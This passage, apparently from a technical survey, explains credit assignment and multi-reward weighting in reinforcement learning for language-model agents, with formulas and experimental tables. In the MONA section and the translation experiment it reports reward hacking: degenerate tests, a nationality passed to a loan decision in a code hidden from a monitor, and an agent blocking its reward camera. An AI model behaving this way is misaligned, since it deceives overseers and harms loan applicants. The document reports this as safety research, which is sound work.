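RUDDER uses ordinary supervised learning on completed episodes to train a model that predicts the final reward. It then gives each step an immediate reward equal to the change in the model's prediction at that step. In the 100-choice example, the first choice would receive +0.5 or −0.5 and the rest would receive nothing.

The redistributed rewards in each episode add up to the original reward, so every policy keeps its expected total. The best policies therefore remain the best even if the prediction model puts the reward in the wrong places. But if training credits each action only with its own redistributed reward, the model's mistakes can bias the gradient estimate. If training also counts the rewards that follow, the estimate stays unbiased but keeps more of the noise.

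On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found RUDDER exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning. On Atari games, it improved PPO's scores, most clearly where rewards came late. Zhang describes several adaptations for language models. One, SPA-RL, trains a small network to estimate an agent's progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and credits each turn with the increase in that estimate.

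*Hindsight* methods start from the outcome and ask which actions were unusually common before a success. For a yes-or-no reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$
\frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{action})} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{action})}{P(\text{success})}.
$$

In the example, the right first choice occurs in every successful episode but in only half of all episodes, so its ratio is 2. Each option at a later choice occurs in half of the successful episodes and half of all episodes, so its ratio is 1 and it deserves no credit.

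Counting works poorly for language because an agent rarely writes the same sentence twice. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a pretrained encoder to place each step in a space where similar meanings lie close together. A step earns credit to the extent that it resembles steps from successful episodes more than it resembles typical ones. Pooling steps with similar meanings reduces the noise but assumes that they have similar value. Two shell commands that differ by one character could lie close together but have opposite effects.

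Other hindsight methods give a language model the finished episode and have it judge which turns mattered. Zhang cautions that knowing the outcome doesn't separate an action's contribution from luck. Suppose a hidden setting determines which of two commands an agent runs, and every run succeeds. Either command could still be better on average, because nobody sees what the other command would have done in each run. One way to find out is to restore the environment to the same state and try both.

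### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents, uses episodes that happen to pass through the same state, such as the same page of an online shop. It compares the rewards that followed different actions there and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole episode.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, identify a weakness in this scheme. Suppose eight episodes reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes action B and succeeds. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, GiGPO's formula gives B an advantage of +0.38 and A an average advantage of −0.05, although a single success says little about B. If B had failed, it would have received a large penalty, so chance outcomes like this mostly add noise to the updates.

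Such lopsided comparisons become more common as the policy selects certain actions more often. They rose from 9% to 28% of repeated states during training, and the reward began to swing widely. The proposed remedy, ECPO, first pulls an action's estimated value toward the average for its state, more strongly if the action has few samples. It then multiplies the credit by roughly the share of reward variance that the choice of action explains.

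In the example, that share is only 2%, so B's extra credit falls to about 0.03. The first correction alone would hardly help here, because ECPO also divides by the standard deviation of the corrected estimates, which enlarges the difference again. In training, each correction alone added about two points on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and the two together added 5.2. The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5 models, averaged over three runs:

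| Method | 1.5B, ALFWorld | 1.5B, WebShop | 7B, ALFWorld | 7B, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 52.6 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 87.5 | 64.6 | 90.8 | 72.4 |
| ECPO | 92.7 | 71.9 | 91.9 | 74.7 |

For the smaller model, correcting the credit added 5.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. For the larger model, the gains were 1.1 and 2.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Even uncorrected, GiGPO's denser credit performed much better than GRPO's single advantage per episode, even though it made training less stable.

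Running more episodes only partly made up for not having the correction. GiGPO reached 90.6% on ALFWorld with ten episodes per task, while ECPO reached 92.7% with eight. Both methods also depend on states repeating, which happens less often on the open web than in a simulated shop.

### Judging the steps themselves

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. People can label the steps, but Math-Shepherd, an early system for mathematics, labels them automatically. It samples several continuations from each step and marks the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

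This labeling gets expensive when much of the task remains. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, analyzes a chain of decisions in which one wrong choice ruins the episode. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy makes the current decision correctly and $P$ the probability that it then gets all the remaining ones right. Measuring the advantage of the correct choice takes about

$$
\frac{1}{(1-p)^2\,P}
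$$

continuations. If every decision has an 80% chance of going right, this is about 230 with ten decisions left and about 20,000 with thirty left. Searching over a tree of continuations doesn't avoid the cost, because each branch still has to reach a success.

A critic can avoid estimating a tiny success probability from rare successes by learning each value from the next one, because the logarithm of that probability changes only modestly at each decision on this chain. The critic's errors must still be small relative to the probability itself. An error of 0.01 is harmless when the chance of success is 0.5, but it is ten times the true value when the chance is 0.001. Li predicts that critics trained on logarithms will do best on long tasks, but offers no experiment to test this.

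Process rewards can also change what training optimizes. If training maximizes the sum of the step scores, 20 steps that each score 0.9 earn twice as much reward as ten such steps, whether or not the extra steps help. Zhang describes PURE, which counts only the worst score among the steps still to come, so a policy can't offset a mistake with safe-looking steps. Rewarding each step for the change in score removes the incentive to add steps, but a policy can still exploit a scoring model that misjudges steps.

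Judging an agent's individual steps is harder than judging steps in a mathematical solution. The quality of a search query depends on what it returns, and sampling continuations requires running the environment again. AgentPRM, another system in the survey, instead trains a temporal-difference critic and reports eight times better sample efficiency than labeling by continuations.

Training can also concentrate on steps where the policy's choice is uncertain. Li proves that a decision can contribute little to the variance of the reward if the policy almost always makes the same choice. CARL, a method Zhang reviews, trained only on the most uncertain steps and matched its full-update baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates. Uncertainty is only a rough guide, though, because a policy can also be uncertain between two phrasings that mean the same thing.

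### Perturbing the whole policy

Evolution strategies don't divide credit among decisions at all. They add random noise to the policy's parameters, run complete episodes with the altered policy and move the parameters toward the alterations that earned more. The contribution of one run is

$$
(r-b)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma},
$$

where $b$ is the baseline, $\varepsilon$ a vector with one standard normal number per parameter, and $\sigma$ the size of the perturbation. The factor $\varepsilon/\sigma$ takes the place of the score and doesn't accumulate as the episode gets longer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, argue that this gives evolution strategies a growing advantage on long tasks. Their derivation assumes that the reward is only weakly related to any single action and that the scores of different actions are uncorrelated. They don't claim that the total variance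 is independent of length, since rewards may also become rarer.

As with other perturbation methods, the noise grows with the number of parameters instead. In the 100-choice example, if all the choices share one parameter and $\sigma = 0.5$, evolution strategies need about 17 episodes, compared with 99 for the score-function estimator, and the 17 would stay the same with any number of choices. If each choice has its own parameter, evolution strategies need about 1,800. A language model shares its parameters across decisions but has billions of them, so we can't tell from this example which method would need fewer episodes.

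Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on Sudoku puzzles in which an agent fills one cell per turn and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. A puzzle with 15 empty cells takes at least 15 turns. The table gives success rates in percent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model:

| Empty cells | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies, fixed $\sigma$ | Evolution strategies, shrinking $\sigma$ |
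|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5 | 90.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 31.3 | 56.3 | 67.7 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| 15 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 53.1 |

The best method changes from PPO to GRPO to evolution strategies as the puzzles get longer. PPO collapsed on the longest puzzles because its critic never learned reliable values from the final reward. The agent trained with GRPO began to waste turns and reached the 45-turn limit, while the agent trained with evolution strategies finished in about 15.

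This is weak evidence for a general advantage. Each test set had only 32 puzzles, and puzzles with more empty cells were also harder in other ways. Most of the 12.5-point lead over GRPO at 15 empty cells came from gradually shrinking $\sigma$. With a fixed $\sigma$, the lead was about two points, which is within the variation between evaluations.

Evolution strategies used much less memory than GRPO, 8.4 gigabytes compared with 58.9, because they need no backpropagation. But they ran four times as many episodes per puzzle, which would be a serious drawback if each episode required a slow experiment or a paid service. The number of perturbations a model needs is uncertain. On the longest puzzles, with a fixed $\sigma$, increasing the perturbations from 8 to 16 raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final success rate from 3% to 23% but left a 9-billion-parameter model at 30%.

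### Verdicts that come weeks later

Suppose a company judges an agent's code changes by whether anyone reverts them within 30 days. If training waits for each batch of judgments, the policy improves at most once a month. If training continues on other signals, the judgments will be about *stale* episodes, produced by an earlier version of the policy.

A milder form of this problem occurs even when verdicts take minutes. Venkatraman and colleagues note that a group-relative method has to wait for the slowest episode in each group. Systems that keep updating the policy while they wait train on older data, especially with large groups.

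The importance weights described earlier can correct for the change in policy, but they add noise. An old episode's weight $w$ is its output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the logarithm of $w$ is roughly normal with variance $v$, then $N$ old episodes are only about as informative as $N e^{-v}$ fresh ones.

If the policy drifts steadily in one direction, $v$ grows with the square of the waiting time. If $v$ is 0.5 after one week, a thousand episodes are worth about 607 fresh ones by then, 135 after two weeks and less than one after four. Shortening the delay or slowing training therefore helps more than collecting extra episodes. Zhang describes a method for agents, SORL, which computes the weights turn by turn and weakens updates that look unreliable.

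Late verdicts can also arrive in a misleading order. A change counts as a failure on the day someone reverts it, but it counts as a success only after the full 30 days. If training uses verdicts as they arrive, the first ones are all failures. If it treats pending cases as successes, some of them are later reverted. Using only episodes whose 30 days are over avoids both errors.

An early proxy, such as a reviewer's first-day rating, lets training start sooner. Let $m$ be the proxy's score and $h$ the final verdict. Training can use $m$ immediately and add a correction of $w(h-m)$ when the verdict arrives, much like the correction for episodes that people rarely judge. If the final verdicts have a variance of 0.25 and the proxy's mean squared error is 0.04, the correction adds about a sixth as much noise as using the late verdicts alone.

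The policy can learn the proxy's mistakes for 30 days before the first correction arrives. Suppose the reviewer overrates long explanations. The first corrections will cover episodes from before the policy began writing long explanations, so they may contain few examples of them. By the time verdicts on the later episodes arrive, training may have made long explanations standard. An early proxy is therefore safer if the policy changes slowly while verdicts are pending.

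### Rewarding only immediate approval

A developer can also choose not to train on later consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to stop a policy from learning multi-step plans that earn a high reward in ways its overseer would not want. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training gives the action no credit for rewards at later steps.

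In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the task. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made the second step trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on good held-out tests. Training with MONA produced better code, though the measured reward was lower.

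In another experiment, ordinary training taught a model to pass an applicant's nationality between steps in a code that hid it from a monitor, and to use it when deciding on a loan. In a simple grid world, an agent learned to block the camera that supplied its reward so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both behaviors without detecting the cheating or using extra information.

MONA works because it multiplies each action's score only by that action's own reward and approval, so writing an easy test gets no extra credit when the later code passes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. The agent still has an incentive to make the current action look good to the overseer.

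This also removes the noise from later decisions and the need to wait for results. In the 100-choice example, one episode is enough if the overseer can tell which first choice is right. If the overseer can't tell, the expected gradient is zero however many episodes are run. MONA therefore gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand in advance. The paper's example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

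The approval must not depend on what happened after the action. When the experimenters let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step cheating could return. An overseer may still spend weeks on an assessment or consult other models, but revising the score after seeing the results would make it depend on outcomes.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step failures, such as flattering a user in one reply, or remove bad habits that a model learned elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for future systems whose plans people might not understand well enough to judge. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

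## Several signals added together

Developers usually want more than one thing from a model. An assistant might earn separate rewards for being helpful, safe and brief, and the usual way to train on all three is to add them up. The expected gradient of a sum is the sum of the expected gradients, so each reward contributes its own term. But a reward that varies little between outputs has little influence on what the policy learns.

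### Influence follows variation

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of reward $R_i$ and $\sigma$ that of the total. They prove that, for large groups, GRPO gives

$$
\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma},
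$$

which is simply $\sigma_i/\sigma$ if the rewards are uncorrelated. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. For a parameter that affects only the first reward, the second is pure noise, and it takes about 26 times as many episodes to detect the right direction as it would with the first reward alone.

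Training can even lower the smaller reward. If the correlation between these two rewards is below −0.2, the numerator for the smaller one is negative, so the episodes that training reinforces tend to score worse on it.

Differences in standard deviation can be accidental. A judge that marks out of 100 has a hundred times the standard deviation of the same judge marking out of 1, so two rewards with equal weights can have very unequal influence.

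Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Chinese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to raise its readability reward by not writing in Chinese, and the share of its outputs in other languages rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, which reduced the share to 5.6%.

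They also tried to repair the readability reward by adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text. With that penalty, ordinary GRPO produced other languages only 1.2% of the time, and a judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 71.5% of cases, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Most of the damage therefore came from a flaw in the readability reward, which dominated because its variance was high.

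### When two criteria count no more than one

Adding rewards and then dividing by the group's standard deviation loses information in another way. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two yes-or-no rewards and groups of two episodes. GRPO's formula gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the episodes' total rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. So when one episode meets neither criterion, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or both.

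Their method, GDPO, also normalizes each reward separately before adding them, then rescales all the advantages in the batch by a common factor. Before that rescaling, total rewards of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −1 and +1, but totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and +2.

Outputs in a group with equal totals get equal advantages, as the two leaflet summaries that both scored 0.5 did. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves this in general. Adding two rewards makes a point of one worth a point of the other, so the equal advantages are a problem only if the developer didn't intend that. Normalizing each reward separately doesn't always break such ties. Liu and colleagues say that it gives nonzero advantages when three episodes score 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but the two normalized rewards cancel exactly, leaving every advantage at zero.

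Separate normalization usually helped in the experiments. One experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. On programming with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points.

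Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. But on the tool task, the model trained this way produced the correct format 0% of the time. One likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When episodes in a group differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that difference. Without the division, such groups contribute little to the gradient compared with groups where correctness varies.

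### A safety criterion that nearly every output meets

Suppose an assistant breaks a safety rule in one reply out of 1,000. The safety reward is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for a violation. A helpfulness reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.3. The safety reward's standard deviation is 0.03, so if the two rewards are uncorrelated, its correlation with the advantage is 0.10. This correlation rises to 0.31 at a violation rate of 1% and to 0.71 at 10%. At the original rate of one in 1,000, 99.2% of groups of eight replies contain no violation, and the safety reward has no effect in those groups.

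Whether this matters depends on what else affects the violation rate. Let $v$ be that rate, and suppose one parameter sets its log-odds. The safety reward pushes the parameter down with a gradient of size $v(1-v)$. If the only opposing gradient comes from violations making replies more helpful, it shrinks in the same proportion as violations become rare. If the safety reward outweighs the benefit of a violation, the violation rate keeps falling and the reward's low variance is harmless, as with the rare penalties discussed earlier.

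The result is different if the same parameter also improves ordinary replies. Suppose that raising it makes the model more willing to do what users ask, which adds 0.02 to average helpfulness per unit whether or not violations are common. The net gradient is then

$$
0.02 - v(1-v).
$$

At the starting rate, the safety reward's pull is 0.001, a twentieth of the push from helpfulness. The violation rate rises to about 2%, twenty times the original rate, where the two balance. If the gain in helpfulness were more than 0.25 per unit, the two would never balance, because $v(1-v)$ can't exceed 0.25.

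The optimizer works correctly in this example. It trades violations for helpfulness at the rate the sum specifies, and equal weights don't require violations to stay at 0.1%.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) analyze training with no safety reward. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that increases with its chance of success. If success and safety are independent among the starting model's outputs to a prompt, this leaves the safety rate unchanged. Otherwise, the covariance between safety and this factor limits the change. For example, if 90% of unsafe outputs succeed at the task but only 50% of safe ones do, the filtered model described earlier, which keeps only the successes, would raise a violation rate of 0.1% to 0.18%.

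They also compared models before and after training on mathematics or code with verifiable rewards. The share of harmful answers to unsafe requests fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, while it rose by 24.8 points in models fine-tuned on worked solutions. But on the largest test, with 1,000 prompts, one 32-billion-parameter model's share rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the prompts used in training. Those prompts didn't include unsafe requests, so any change in how the models answered such requests came through shared parameters.

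A driving experiment shows that performance on a criterion can get worse during training even when the criterion is included in the sum. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an equally weighted sum of four rewards. Three were for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction, and the fourth combined progress with other measures such as comfort. The progress score rose from 0.84 to 0.97, but the share of collision-free scenes fell from 95.3% to 89.1%, and compliance with driving direction fell from 97.8% to 87.6%.

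The model already obeyed traffic lights 99.3% of the time, so the experimenters left that rule out of the sum, and compliance fell only slightly, to 98.9%. Presumably, faster progress conflicted less with this rule than with the others. Low variance can't fully explain the drift, since compliance with the drivable-area rule started at only 78.9% and still fell to 62.5%.

### Giving every reward equal influence

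If $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, normalizing each one separately gives them all a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. This overrides any priorities implied by the original scales, which is harmless if those scales were accidental. But if the developer scored safety from 0 to 10 and style from 0 to 1 to make safety count ten times as much, normalization erases that difference unless the developer restores it with an explicit weight.

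Giving every criterion equal influence also magnifies those that hardly matter. Suppose a style judge gives all answers nearly the same score, with random variation of about 0.01, while helpfulness varies by 0.3. The style score's correlation with the advantage is 0.03 if the two scores are simply added, but 0.71, the same as helpfulness, if each is normalized first. Training then needs about twice as many episodes to detect which answers are more helpful, or about ten times as many with nine such criteria.

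Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when some objectives matter more than others, as with safety and style, or when some reward models are less reliable. Equal weighting suited one of their tests, a choice among 50 options with three noisy rewards, because all three rewards measured much the same underlying value and the one with the largest variance was the noisiest. In another test, they combined a reward model that tends to score long answers higher with a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. They consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals, but it also means the model learned very little.

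Normalizing each reward separately does little to reduce the rare violations in the safety example. In groups without a violation, the safety reward is still constant, so there is nothing to normalize. In a group of eight with one violation, normalization roughly triples the safety advantage, but dividing helpfulness by 0.3 also roughly triples the helpfulness advantage. The violation rate therefore still settles at about 2%.

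Explicit weights can also fail to set priorities. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward for correct answers and an easier reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME competition problems by less than one percentage point. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

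### Rescaling by variance, correlation or room to improve

Other methods adjust the weights during training. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, normalize each reward separately but then weight it in proportion to its standard deviation, on the grounds that higher variance indicates a stronger learning signal. With developer-set weights $w_k$, the advantage is

$$
A = \frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k A_k}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}
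  = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_k - \operatorname{mean}(r_k))}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}.
$$

The second form follows because $\sigma_k A_k$ is the reward minus its mean. The weighting therefore undoes the separate normalization, so within a group each reward has the same influence as in a plain sum, and only the size of each group's update changes. When rewards conflict, their sum varies little. GRPO scales up the small differences that remain, while DVAO doesn't. With two rewards of equal variance and a correlation of −0.9, DVAO's advantages are about 4.5 times smaller than GRPO's.

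*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the plain sum and changes only the divisor, which is the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation with itself. For two rewards, the divisor is $\sqrt2$ if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are perfectly correlated. This preserves the developer's weights within a group but changes how much one prompt counts relative to another.

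The table compares the methods on the two problems described earlier. It leaves out any rescaling shared by the whole batch.

| Method | Influence of rewards with standard deviations 1 and 5 | Advantages for totals of 0 and 1 | Advantages for totals of 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | 0.20 and 0.98 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Sum minus its mean | 0.20 and 0.98 | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| Separate normalization | 0.71 and 0.71 | ±1 | ±2 |
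| DVAO | 0.20 and 0.98 | ±1 | ±1 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.20 and 0.98 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |

Neither DVAO nor CorrGRPO fixes either problem, but both did well in their own experiments. On mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model, DVAO averaged 42.2% accuracy with 99.9% of answers within the length limit, compared with 39.0% and 96.4% for GRPO on the summed signals. GDPO's accuracy fell to 13.4%, below the untrained model's 25.8%. Separate normalization alone can't explain that drop, because the same method without GDPO's final batch rescaling reached 38.8%.

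Hu and colleagues trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. For a 3-billion-parameter model, task success under attack was 66.9% with GRPO and 84.4% with CorrGRPO, but the share of successful attacks also rose from 0% to 1.5%. On a separate security benchmark, CorrGRPO reduced successful attacks for all three models tested, in one case from 13.5% to 6.2%.

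A third approach gives less weight to rewards the policy has already mastered. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately and multiplies it by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the average reward in the batch as a share of its possible range and $\gamma$ sets how strongly mastery reduces the weight. This can reverse the sign of an episode's advantage. If an episode scores +1.5 after normalization on a criterion that is 95% mastered and −0.5 on one that is half mastered, training encourages it when $\gamma$ is below 0.48 and discourages it above that.

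For a safety criterion, this is nearly the opposite of what a developer would want. At a violation rate of 0.1% and $\gamma = 0.75$, the safety reward keeps only 0.6% of its weight. If helpfulness averages 0.6, the violation rate in the earlier example would settle at roughly 8% instead of 2%. Wang and colleagues note that their method doesn't guarantee that mastered objectives stay mastered. It beat GDPO on accuracy in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, but more of its answers exceeded the length limit in 10 of them.

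The experiments don't settle which method is best. When Wang and colleagues compared several on another mathematics task, GDPO averaged 42.6% and DVAO 40.0%, reversing the order that Jiang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues' own method reached 49.9%, but the untrained model already scored 47.8%, though its answers were much longer. Each result averages only two or three runs.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

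A developer who wants to keep violations below a certain rate can set that limit directly. Training then maximizes the main reward minus a penalty $\lambda\,(v-d)$, where $v$ is the violation rate, $d$ the limit and $\lambda$ a *multiplier* that training adjusts. The multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it. In the safety example, keeping violations at 0.1% would require a multiplier of about 20, but the developer wouldn't need to know that in advance.

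Girgis and colleagues found that GRPO interferes with this if it adds the rewards and penalties before normalizing. The effective multiplier on a penalty is then $\lambda$ times the ratio of the penalty's standard deviation to the total's, so raising one multiplier also changes the effective weight of everything else. They therefore normalize each reward and penalty separately before applying the multipliers. In the driving experiment, this raised compliance with the drivable area from 78.9% before training to 92.8%, compared with 88.7% when they added first. Compliance still fell short of the 99% target, and the progress score dropped from 0.84 to 0.80.

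When a developer sets a limit on violations instead of an exchange rate between goals, the limit also permits violations up to that level. In a small grid world with a 1% limit on stepping into lava, normalizing the signals before adding them let violations rise toward the limit. Girgis and colleagues count this as a success because the agent used its allowance. Adding the signals first kept violations near zero, so this less faithful method was safer if fewer violations are always better.

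Very low limits are also hard to enforce. At a true violation rate of 0.1%, 36% of batches with 1,024 episodes contain no violation. The multiplier falls after each of these batches, even if the policy is exactly at its limit.

Another alternative to adding signals is to let one criterion cancel the others. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward scheme in which a clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is. Extra helpfulness therefore can't make up for a violation, but the scheme doesn't strengthen the training pressure against rare violations. If helpfulness averages 0.6, a violation in the earlier example lowers the reward by 0.6 instead of 1, and the violation rate would settle at about 3%.

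Canceling can also remove useful differences. When Girgis and colleagues trained on a driving score that falls to zero after any serious violation, the average score dropped from 0.65 to 0.61. When they trained with separately normalized constraints, it rose to 0.77.
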